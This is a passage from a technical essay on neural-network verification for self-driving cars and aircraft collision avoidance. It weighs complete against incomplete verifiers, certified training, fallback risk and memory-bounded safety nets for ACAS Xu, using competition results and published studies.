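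Waymo put these cars on the road without proving a property of their neural networks. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria for approving a new version, including simulated emergencies, predicted crash rates, cybersecurity and compliance with traffic law. In the simulated emergencies, Waymo compares the software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. A committee weighs the results, and a safety board decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the accept-only-if-proved rule, people would have driven all 270 million miles, because no proof was available.

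A network that drives better than a human on average may still drive worse in some conditions. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a closed construction zone and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but its good record on city streets is little evidence of how its cars handle a closed freeway. The network and its fallback have to be compared region by region, because a human driver may be safer in some regions but more dangerous in others.

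### Handing over in flight

Switching to the fallback can be dangerous even when the fallback is good. Favarò and colleagues treat improper stops and stranded cars as a separate safety criterion, with stricter attention to places near high-speed roads. A stopped car can at least wait for help, but an aircraft has to keep flying while something else takes control.

Let n be the risk of an accident if the network handles a region, f the risk if the fallback handles it, and h the risk added by the handover. Rejecting the network in that region makes flying more dangerous if

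f + h > n.

This can happen even when f equals n. The worst case for a collision-avoidance network would be a patchwork of proved and unproved regions, because the aircraft might cross several boundaries in the last seconds before a collision. Designers can reduce h by handing over early, while the other aircraft is still far away, or by using the network only in one large connected region. A verifier that decides more cases also helps if its extra proofs fill gaps between the proved regions.

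A fallback can also cause trouble by raising too many alarms. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) studied how long air traffic alerts lasted and how controllers responded, and estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts in the upper airspace of one West African system as false. Suppose a network could detect the same conflicts with far fewer nuisance alerts, but a verifier left its safety property undecided. The certifier would reject the network, and the old system would keep raising false alarms.

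How much harm that does is uncertain. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots performed a task resembling flight control while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, they complied with fewer warnings but did better at the flying task, perhaps because they paid less attention to the alerts. The experienced controllers in the radar study, who were managing real traffic, showed no sign of ignoring true alerts. Anyone who claims that a rejected network would have made flying safer by reducing false alarms therefore needs evidence of how the people hearing those alarms would have responded to them.

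### What a better fallback can do

Defenders of the argument can reply that a dangerous fallback is a reason to improve the fallback. The count of 100 candidates can test this reply if each network is meant for a different fleet of cars. Suppose that a fleet has 18 injury crashes a year with a good network and 300 with a bad one. With human drivers as the fallback, it has 100. The ratio of 18 to 100 matches Waymo's figure, and the 300 is invented. With the incomplete verifier, 50 fleets use good networks and 50 use human drivers, which gives

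50 × 18 + 50 × 100 = 5,900 injury crashes a year.

The table compares this with a complete verifier, and with a complete verifier that wrongly proves one bad network. It also shows the effect of better fallbacks, such as human drivers with improved emergency braking.

| Verifier | Fallback has 100 crashes | Fallback has 30 crashes | Fallback has 18 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 5,900 | 2,400 | 1,800 |
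| Complete | 3,440 | 2,040 | 1,800 |
| Complete, with one false proof | 3,640 | 2,310 | 2,082 |

With ordinary human drivers as the fallback, the complete verifier prevents 2,460 injury crashes a year. It remains far better than the incomplete one even after a false proof, and the bad network would have to cause more than 2,560 crashes a year to reverse that advantage. But if engineers can improve the fallback from 100 crashes to 30, they prevent 3,500 crashes without changing the verifier, which is more than completeness prevents.

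When the fallback is as safe as a good network, completeness prevents no crashes, and a single false proof makes the complete verifier the more dangerous choice. Conventional avionics software may be nearly that safe, since it has gone two decades without a death blamed on code that implemented its requirements wrongly, but human drivers are not.

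## How often networks that satisfy the property go unproved

The numbers in the example of 100 candidates, where an incomplete verifier proves 50 of the 80 good networks, were invented. In real tests, the share of true properties that verifiers fail to prove ranges from zero to probably well over 90%. It depends on the method, the size of the input region and, most of all, how engineers trained the network.

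Researchers can rarely measure exactly how often true properties go unproved, because an undecided property may be false. They can only bound the share of properties that are true, as Maleki and colleagues did with images of digits. That share lies between the share a verifier proves and the share no attack refutes. Most published figures also count single properties, such as the robustness of one image, rather than whole networks. A network usually has to satisfy many properties, so one inconclusive result can make a network fail certification even if it satisfies them all.

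### Proved shares by method

The 2026 verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, lets us compare methods on identical networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, computes linear bounds over the whole input region and never splits it. Agate, an early version of a new tool, uses interval analysis and splits the region. For each of the six sets of properties below, at least one of the leading complete tools settled every query. If that tool's answers are right, they give the number of true properties in the set.

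| Networks | True properties | Proved by linear bounds without splitting | Proved by intervals with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 121 | 120 | 0 |
| Digit classifier with distorted images | 64 | 53 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 139 | 54 | 85 |
| Sentence classifiers | 418 | 161 | 162 |
| Networks from the ReluSplitter set | 96 | 28 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controllers | 59 | 14 | 0 |

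Linear bounds alone failed to prove 1 of 121 true properties for the malware classifiers and 45 of 59 for the taxiing controllers. On the collision-avoidance networks, crude interval bounds combined with splitting proved more true properties than tighter bounds alone.

No entrant ran intervals without splitting. That method can't prove more than intervals with splitting, so Agate's 85 and 162 are rough upper limits for it. Agate's zeros are less informative. It proved nothing about the taxiing controllers even though they have only four inputs to split, so the cause may be features missing from the software.

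The ReluSplitter set mixes networks with altered versions of them that are harder to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University wrote the program that alters them. It makes some of a network's stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes, so the altered network is exactly as safe as the original. SuperSimple proved fewer than a third of the true properties in the set.

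Competition results can exaggerate the gap, because the organisers want hard problems. The designers of one set of problems for CIFAR-100 image classifiers removed every image that plain linear bounds could handle. On that set, SuperSimple proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

A fairer comparison uses all the images in a standard test set. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, for two classifiers that other researchers published in 2024. A radius of 2/255 means an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 2 steps on its scale of 255.

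| Radius | Proved by fast incomplete bounds | Proved by complete search |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| 8/255 | 34.64% | 35.44% |

Complete search added almost 12 percentage points at the small radius and less than one at the large radius, probably because fewer robust images were left to prove at the large radius. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the same designs and also attacked them. At 2/255, linear bounds proved 50.09% of the images robust and 68.76% withstood the attack, so a better verifier could have gained at most 18.7 points. At 8/255, the figures were 32.33% and 38.06%, so it could have gained less than 6. Most images that the linear bounds failed to prove at the large radius were not robust, so no verifier could have proved them.

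Much of the improvement over plain linear bounds comes from β-CROWN, a 2021 method that includes the constraints from each split when computing the bounds. In tests reported in *Veriphi* (2026), β-CROWN raised the share proved by up to 9% over plain linear bounds.

### 60,000 properties and 2,994 timeouts

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, the first author of that comparison, also prepared a larger test for the competition. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with current methods for making networks provable. α,β-CROWN was then run on 10,000 images per network, with 1,000 seconds per image to decide whether every slightly altered version receives the right label.

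Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 (4.99%) were still undecided when time ran out. Run one after another, the timeouts alone would take one machine almost 35 days. Ladner and colleagues give results for each network. The last column below adds the undecided share to the proved share, which gives the highest possible share of true properties. TinyImageNet is a harder collection with 200 classes, and the wide networks have larger layers than the standard ones.

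| Network | Accuracy | Proved | Undecided | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
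| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Most failures to prove robustness occurred because the property was false. For the standard network at 2/255, 27.38% of the properties are false. In more than half of these cases, the network mislabels even the unaltered image.

The undecided share is still large enough to cast doubt on which network is better. At 2/255, a certifier who counts timeouts as failures ranks the standard network 5.76 points above the wide one. But the true share lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one. Suppose that the same fraction t of the undecided properties is true for both. The wide network is then the more robust if

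60.28 + 14.33t > 66.04 + 6.58t, or t > 0.74.

So the ranking reverses if about three quarters or more of the undecided properties are true.

Some evidence suggests that t is high. The competition used 60 of these properties, chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty, with an average time limit of six minutes each. SuperSimple's standard attack found counterexamples for 11 of them, and no other tool found more, although several searched for much longer. If an attack usually finds a counterexample quickly when one exists, then most properties still undecided after 1,000 seconds are true, and the wide network may well be the more robust one. However, a property with a hard-to-find counterexample would also remain undecided, so this is only a guess.

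The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, but their rankings are less easily reversed. For any value of t shared by both networks in a pair, the standard network stays ahead at 8/255 and the wide one on TinyImageNet.

The accept-only-if-proved rule can therefore favor a worse component as well as reject good ones. A certifier who chose between the two networks by proved share at 2/255 would pick the standard one, which is less accurate and possibly less robust.

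Reducing the number of unproved cases by raising the time limit takes a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit for each CIFAR-10 image from 1,000 seconds to 100 and found that the same trained networks came out best. The total verification time at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for one training method and from 1,585 hours to 227 for another. They would like researchers to focus on networks that take little computation to verify, instead of raising the proved share with longer and longer runs.

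That advice suits people who compare training methods, since they need only a reliable ranking. A certifier who needs a proof for one region still has no proof after a timeout, whether the verifier ran for 100 seconds or 1,000.

### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

On some small networks, the gap between the properties that hold and those that verifiers can prove has closed completely. ACAS Xu advises aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision, and a set of 45 networks built for it has been a standard test for verifiers since 2017. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe the situation and scores each of five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

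The test has ten properties, four of which researchers check on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. The first verifier run on them took between seconds and days per query, and some runs never finished. Reluplex still left about a fifth of a similar set of queries undecided in the 2019 comparison with branch-and-bound.

The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per query, so that the whole set would fit into six hours. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

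| Tool | Proved | Violated | Undecided or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck (each) | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 3 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 7 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 9 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 68 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 94 |

One of the slowest queries took α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds, PyRAT 13.1 and Vibecheck 18.1. NeuralSAT took 43 seconds and nnenum 67, and the other eight tools did not settle it. Many of α,β-CROWN's other proofs took about two seconds. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement since 2017, but the differences between tools that ran in the same competition come mostly from their algorithms.

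A certifier using SuperSimple would accept 54 of the 139 true properties, and one using α,β-CROWN would accept all of them. One using NeuralSAT would also accept all 139, because the three queries it missed all involve false properties. The 47 false properties, a quarter of the total, would remain unmet whichever tool the certifier used.

Three hundred neurons is tiny by current standards, but size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the competition's properties for it. Some of those properties let an attacker change only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's neurons stable. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of three much smaller networks that recognise traffic signs. The best tool found counterexamples to 36 of them and left nine undecided.

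### Networks at Airbus and Collins Aerospace

Airbus has tested verifiers on networks for planning aircraft maintenance. Engineers can simulate the stress in each part of an aircraft from the loads the aircraft has borne, but the simulations are too slow for everyday use, so a surrogate network learns to approximate them. Airbus could use the stress estimates to tailor maintenance to each aircraft instead of assuming the worst case for the whole fleet.

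*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) examines prototype neural networks that turn 216 loads into 81 stresses. The property requires that if input errors change every load by up to 5%, no stress changes by more than 5%, or by more than 1 where the original stress value is 10 or less. Airbus had previously checked this by trying random inputs near each point, which was slow and could never cover them all.

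The new procedure first runs an attack to look for counterexamples, then uses linear bounds to try to prove the property for the points where the attack found none, and finally runs an exact optimisation program on the rest, with a limit of 300 seconds per point. The table gives the results for 1,000 test points on two networks, one trained with 2 passes through the data and the other with 500.

| Step | 2 passes | 500 passes |
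|---|---|---|
| Attack finds a violation | 442 | 448 |
| Linear bounds prove the property | 554 | 529 |
| Exact search proves the property | 4 | 23 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 |

The linear bounds proved 99.3% of the true properties for the lightly trained network and 95.8% for the other. Without the exact step, an engineer would have left 4 or 23 stable points out of 1,000 unproved. Violations cause far more failures, since nearly half the points are unstable and would fail with any verifier. Airbus has more to gain from training more stable networks, which Ducoffe and colleagues were already working on, than from using a more complete verifier.

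The faster steps matter mainly because they save time. For the lightly trained network, exact search alone took 267 seconds and the full procedure took 16.6. For the other network, the times were 1,091 and 320 seconds, and 307 of those 320 seconds were spent on the last 23 points. Each of those points took about 13 seconds, while a point that linear bounds could settle took a few thousandths of a second.

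As in the competition, a simple attack found every violation, and the exact search found no others. The researchers expect verification to slow down as they train the networks to be more stable, because counterexamples will be harder to find and more points will go on to the slower methods.

The remaining-life predictor from Collins Aerospace, which the company examined with EASA for the ForMuLA report, also leaves no gap. It estimates how much longer a mechanical part will last from a series of sensor readings. Collins contributed three versions, with 400 to 800 inputs each, to the verification competition. The properties come in three kinds:

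- robustness, where between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40% and the prediction must stay close to its original value;
- monotonicity, where inputs shift by 5% to 20% and the prediction must move in the expected direction;
- "if-then" rules, where inputs in given ranges must lead to a prediction in a given range.

In the 2026 competition, seven tools settled all 62 queries, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. CORA proved the same 45 properties but found none of the counterexamples. That difference would not matter to a certifier who accepts only proved properties.

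Collins also supplied a much larger network with 1.2 million inputs. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties, so it provides no data on how many true properties go unproved.

A verifier can reach a conclusive result on every point in a test set without proving the property for the whole component. The Airbus study covers 1,000 points and their immediate surroundings, and Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove stability over the whole range of loads. Even a verifier that is always conclusive on small regions may often be inconclusive on large ones.

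### Training networks to be provable

The largest gaps appear in networks that were not trained for verification. Image classifiers are usually made robust through adversarial training. For each training image, an attack searches for the small change that most increases the network's loss, and training adjusts the weights to handle it. The resulting network resists attacks well but may be almost impossible to verify.

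Certified training uses the verifier during training. It computes bounds on the network's outputs for all permitted alterations of an image, then adjusts the weights to improve the worst outcome that the bounds allow. This favors networks whose robustness is easy to prove.

Training usually uses interval analysis to compute bounds, although it is the loosest method. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains that tighter methods do worse in training because their loss changes less smoothly as the weights change.

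Recent versions mix the two approaches. A loss is a number that measures how badly the network does, and training tries to reduce it. Let A be the loss on the worst alteration that the attack finds and V the highest loss that the interval bounds allow. The true worst case lies somewhere between them. One widely used method, MTL-IBP, minimises

αV + (1 − α)A,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose that the loss of the example network is simply its output y. An attack finds y = 1, and interval analysis allows y = 2. With α = 0.25, training would try to reduce 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25. A larger α makes the network easier to prove but usually less accurate.

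De Palma compared adversarially trained networks with networks of the same design that had certified training. A complete verifier had up to 600 seconds per image.

| Test | Training | Accuracy | Withstand attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
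| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |

(The proved shares cover only the first 500 images of each test set, which is why one of them slightly exceeds the share that withstood attack.)

At 2/255, the adversarially trained network resisted a strong set of attacks on 73% of the 500 images, but the verifier proved only six (1.2%) robust. Some of the images that withstood the attacks may have undiscovered counterexamples, but even if half did, the verifier would have failed to prove more than 90% of the robust ones.

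Certified training raised the proved share by 63 percentage points, about five times the gain from adding complete search to fast bounds on the 2024 network. An engineer with a low proved share should therefore usually look at how the network was trained before buying more computing time for the verifier.

The certified network mislabels more ordinary images than the adversarially trained one. At 2/255 it mislabels about 185 images in 1,000, compared with 118, and at 8/255 it mislabels 449, compared with 218. If disturbed inputs are rare, these extra mistakes could do more harm than the attacks that the proof rules out. The third premise of the set argument excludes this kind of design change.

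Training on interval bounds alone nearly eliminates the gap but lowers accuracy even further. In the retraining tests by Kaulen and colleagues, a network trained this way was only 67.35% accurate on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 80.04% for a mixed method. Linear bounds proved the network robust on 53.21% of images, and it withstood attack on 57.50%, so a complete verifier could have added at most about 4 points.

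How much accuracy a network loses through certified training depends on the task. On handwritten digits, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, one of Kaulen and colleagues' networks was 98.66% accurate and provably robust on 93.73% of the images. The size of the region matters too. *Veriphi* reports that when the attacker could shift each colour value by only a quarter of a step, 94% of CIFAR-10 images were proved robust with adversarial training and almost none with pure interval training.

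Training networks to be provable also sacrifices less accuracy than it used to. De Palma trained a certified network both to satisfy the bounds and to imitate the internal signals of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. At 2/255, this raised average accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and the proved share from 63.51% to 64.43%. Kaulen and colleagues found comparable gains in several older methods just by tuning their settings more carefully.

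The published shares of inputs proved to satisfy the property are probably a little too high. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose training settings by checking which do best on the test images. When the team chose the settings on separate images instead, the CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 were worse for every method they tried. An applicant who quotes a proved share to a certification authority should measure it on inputs that played no part in the design.

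### The worst case

No verifier can be expected to prove the property for every network that satisfies it, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore make all such problems fast to solve, which would show that P equals NP.

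The logic puzzles in the SAT ReLU benchmark show why verification is difficult. They are instances of 3-SAT, a problem in which each clause has three terms. Edoardo Manino's translation turns a puzzle with v variables and c clauses into a network with only c + 2v hidden neurons, so a fast verifier would also solve these puzzles quickly.

NP-completeness does not prove that verification takes exponential time in the worst case, but even a subexponential algorithm can be too slow to be practical. If the number of steps grew as 2 to the power √n, a problem with 10,000 variables would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. A faster method for 3-SAT also would not automatically yield a faster verifier. Converting a network into a 3-SAT problem requires encoding the digits of its weights and intermediate results, which can take far more variables than the network has neurons.

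Worst-case results are a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all of Manino's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables, but timed out on 1,433 images for one classifier that Kaulen had trained to be provable.

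## When completeness decides whether a component can be used

A timeout matters to a certifier only if it changes the decision about the component. Suppose the certifier accepts a component when a verifier proves at least a share m of the required cases. An incomplete verifier proves a share i of them, and a complete one, in the time available, proves a share c. Completeness decides whether the component can be used only if

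i < m ≤ c.

If i is at least m, the incomplete verifier is good enough. If c is less than m, the component fails with either verifier, usually because it violates the property too often.

The gap between i and c can be small. For the Airbus network trained with 500 passes through the data, completeness would have mattered only for an m between 52.9% and 55.2%. For the 2024 image classifier at a radius of 2/255, the range was wider, from 51.35% to 63.24%.

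A certifier can't choose m by looking at what verifiers achieve, because m depends on what happens in the cases that stay unproved.

### With no fallback

If nothing can take over from the network, m is 100%, and a single unknown result is enough to keep the component from being used. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues take this position in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* on networks that stand in for larger aerospace programs, writing that nobody can certify one for an aircraft without exhaustively verifying that it is safe.

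An incomplete verifier has little chance of reaching 100% when there are many cases. Suppose it proves each true case with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. Its chance of proving all of 1,000 true cases is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

and with 10,000 cases the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. (Real failures tend to cluster in difficult regions, so the true chance is probably better than this.) A complete verifier with enough time proves every one of them.

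Completeness seems to matter most here, but this situation requires a network with no violations, and those are rare. The ACAS Xu networks, Collins Aerospace's remaining-life predictor and the Airbus networks all violate some of their required properties, so at m = 100% they fail with any sound verifier.

Sometimes the requirement is at fault. The ACAS Xu networks imitate a large table of precomputed decisions. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the ten standard test properties against the table itself. The table has five parts, one for each advisory the system might have issued a second earlier. Nine properties apply to all five parts and one applies to a single part, and ten of the resulting 46 checks failed.

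A network that copied the table perfectly would fail the same checks. Researchers originally tested some of these properties on only a few of the 45 networks, so some of the failures may come from applying a property more widely than its designers intended. Even so, an applicant should check whether the reference system passes before asking for a stronger verifier.

### A network backed by the original table

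ACAS Xu began as a table, so engineers can fall back on that table for any region of its inputs. But the table takes up several gigabytes, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives flight management computers with 512 MB of memory as an example of current hardware.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a hybrid design that uses neural networks where they agree with the lookup table and keeps pieces of the table for everywhere else.

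1. They cut the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table.
2. For each box, they listed the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. They tried to prove that the network gives only advisories from that list, anywhere in the box.
4. Where the proof failed, they put the box in a "safety net", which holds the matching piece of the table.

In flight, a small program first checks whether the current situation lies in one of the stored boxes. If it does, the program uses the table; otherwise, it uses the network. The table is an approved standard, so there is little risk here that the fallback is worse than the network.

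In 87% of the boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, and the network must give that advisory. In the rest, the boundary between two or more advisories runs through the box, and the network may give any of those advisories. Property 3 therefore requires slightly less than exact agreement with the table.

Damour and colleagues applied the method to a reduced problem. They fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only situations where the aircraft had already lost their vertical separation. This left three inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its heading) and 304,000 boxes.

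They first ran DeepPoly, the linear bound method, over all the boxes, which took 14 to 16 minutes depending on the network, or about three milliseconds per box. They then gave the undecided boxes to two complete verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, which took 48 to 63 hours. DeepPoly did well where the advisories had very different scores and badly where the scores were close. The hard boxes were mostly ones where the system orders a turn, so they matter disproportionately in an encounter.

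The number of boxes that failed can be worked out from the memory they occupy. A box with three inputs has a lowest and a highest value for each, and six numbers of four bytes make 24 bytes. Damour and colleagues tested one earlier set of networks and two designs of their own, but the published sizes for their own designs conflict:

| Networks | Memory for failed boxes | Failed boxes | Share of 304,000 |
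|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier networks | 974 kB | about 40,600 | 13% |
| New, layers of equal width | 4.1 kB or 162 kB | about 170 or 6,750 | 0.06% or 2.2% |
| New, layers of decreasing width | 4.0 kB or 39 kB | about 170 or 1,600 | 0.05% or 0.5% |

The smaller figure in each pair appears in the text of the 2021 paper, while *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* quotes the larger one from the same work.

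The larger figures seem more plausible. Damour and colleagues say the failed boxes take roughly a tenth as much memory as the networks. According to Boniol and colleagues, a standard ACAS Xu network takes about 53 kB, so 45 of them take 2.4 MB. That is about 15 times 162 kB, but almost 600 times 4.1 kB. This evidence is indirect and doesn't settle the matter.

Fortunately, the conflict makes no difference to whether the system fits. If the verifiers had proved nothing at all, the 304,000 boxes would have taken

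304,000 × 24 bytes = 7.3 MB,

plus a little more for the advisories. With 512 MB available, m is zero. The two or three days of complete verification made the safety net smaller, but they did not decide whether anyone could use the hybrid. A table this small would also have fitted without any networks.

### How many boxes may stay unproved

A working system has to handle other speeds too. The table has 12 values for each aircraft's speed, which leave 11 intervals between them, so the number of boxes becomes

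11 × 11 × 304,000 = 36.784 million.

Each box now has five inputs and takes 40 bytes, so storing all 36.784 million boxes would take 1.47 GB, almost three times the available memory. (The 2021 paper writes the number of boxes as "36,784.10⁶" with a decimal comma, which English readers could easily mistake for nearly 37 billion.)

For K boxes of b bytes each, a computer with memory M and networks of size N has room for an unproved share of at most (M − N)/(bK). The required proved share is therefore

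m = 1 − (M − N)/(bK).

The published sizes of the networks also conflict. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives 122 and 218 MB for the two new designs. But in a later talk, Pagetti (2023), one of the hybrid's designers, gives 3 MB for a set of ACAS Xu networks. MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, gives the same figure in its guide *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*. This is close to the 2.4 MB calculated above. The larger figures may have the wrong units.

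| Memory for networks | Memory left for boxes | Largest unproved share | Required proved share m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218 MB | 294 MB | 20% | 80% |
| 122 MB | 390 MB | 27% | 73% |
| 2.4 MB | 510 MB | 35% | 65% |

Damour and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it understates the memory required. It counts only the coordinates of the boxes, not the advisories stored with them, and assumes the flight computer runs nothing else. The true m would be higher in every row.

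The reduced problem doesn't show how many of the 36.784 million boxes would fail. If the shares stayed the same, even the earlier networks would leave only 13% unproved after complete verification, which is below all three limits. Completeness would then be decisive only if DeepPoly alone left more than 20% to 35% of the boxes undecided, depending on the limit.

Complete verification would also take much longer. If the time grew in proportion to the number of boxes, DeepPoly would take about 30 hours and the two complete verifiers would take 240 to 320 days. But engineers could divide the boxes among a hundred computers and finish in a few days, and current verifiers are far faster than Reluplex was.

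The 36.784 million boxes cover only aircraft that have already lost vertical separation. In the table that Boniol and colleagues describe, the time until loss of vertical separation has ten possible values. If each value needs its own boxes, storing all of them takes 14.7 GB, and only 2% to 3.5% can stay unproved. The earlier networks would far exceed that limit, even with a complete verifier. The new designs would meet it if their unproved shares carried over to all ten values, though at 2.2% the first would only just do so. A verifier that left a few more true cases undecided could then make the design unusable.

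But before getting a better verifier, the applicant should look at how the software stores the boxes. They lie on a fixed grid, so the software can number them instead of storing their coordinates. One bit per box can record whether the network may be used there, which takes 4.6 MB for 36.784 million boxes. The table has about 45 million grid points for one value of the time to lost separation, and a one-byte advisory for each takes another 45 MB. The bits and the advisories both fit, and m is zero again.

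With all ten values, the same scheme takes about 495 MB, which would barely fit alongside small networks on a computer that ran nothing else.

The memory limit is harder to avoid when several aircraft approach at once. ACAS Xu then combines the scores of the advisories for each of them, so the fallback has to store five two-byte scores at every grid point in place of one advisory. For the full table, this takes about 4.5 GB. After setting aside 46 MB for the bits and 2.4 MB for the networks, the computer has room for about a tenth of it, so m is roughly 90%. (The verifier would also have to prove that the network's scores are close to the table's, which is harder than proving that it picks the same advisory.)

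The only larger published estimate supports the same conclusion. Boniol and colleagues cite a 2023 doctoral thesis in which the networks and safety net for one part of the table take about 65 MB with one input held fixed. Five parts would take 325 MB. If letting that input vary multiplied this by ten, the hybrid would need more than 3 GB, hardly less than the original table.

In other systems, unknowns reduce performance instead of using more memory. Suppose a fallback controller steers an aircraft safely but burns 5% more fuel, and the operator will accept an overall increase of 1%. The fallback may then fly for up to 20% of the time, so m is 80%, measured by flying time rather than by the number of boxes. An aircraft spends most of its time with no other aircraft nearby, so a network could be unproved in many close-range boxes and still meet the target easily.

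### Checking every grid point

If the inputs can take only a finite number of values, engineers can avoid unknowns altogether by running the network on every possible input and comparing its answers with the table. This method needs no verifier, because running a network always produces an answer.

Johann Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They used two simplified, open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. HCAS advises pilots to turn, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend. The researchers ran the networks at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. The sizes below are in MiB, which are about 5% larger than MB.

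| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems fit into 512 MB. The VCAS corrections take up so much memory mainly because each needs about 280 bytes in the format used. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a plain binary format, at 17 bytes per correction, would reduce the whole VCAS system to about 20 MiB. This would save far more memory than any plausible improvement in the networks.

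The stored corrections fix every mistake the network makes at a grid point, so the combined system agrees with the table at all of them. A worse network only makes the list of corrections longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's objectives for machine learning more convincingly than statistics can, including the one that requires a limit on how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on its training data.

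A grid check doesn't cover the inputs between its points. The example network computes the absolute value of x, so the property "y is at least 0.1" is false at x = 0, where the output is zero. If engineers check only x = −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the smallest output is 0.2 and the property holds at all six points. Interval analysis of the box from −0.2 to 0.2 gives a range of 0 to 0.4 and leaves the property undecided, so the engineers know that something may be wrong. The boxes of Damour and colleagues give this protection against violations between grid points.

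Christensen and colleagues deal with the gap by rounding each measured situation to the nearest grid point before their system consults the networks or the corrections. In the small example, an input of 0 would become −0.2 or 0.2, so the network would produce only outputs that had been checked. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) also uses rounded inputs to verify collision-avoidance networks. If engineers run the sweep on the same hardware and software as the aircraft, it also captures the floating-point effects that can make ordinary verifiers give wrong results.

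With rounding, the advisory is correct for the grid point but may be wrong for the aircraft's actual position. The error now comes from the grid rather than the network. In HCAS, the points are 25 feet apart at distances below 100 feet, 2,000 feet apart between 7,000 and 21,000 feet, and 8,000 feet apart at the largest distances. Angles are spaced 9° apart, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5°, which moves it almost 1,600 feet sideways at a distance of 20,000 feet.

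Whether this is acceptable depends on how the original system handles points that fall between grid points, and accounts differ. Christensen and colleagues write that the original tables interpolate between the scores at neighbouring points, and that they deliberately depart from this by rounding. Boniol and colleagues say the original chooses the nearest point. MathWorks warns that the wrong interpolation method can lead to collisions. An applicant who relies on a grid check therefore has to show separately that the rounding is safe.

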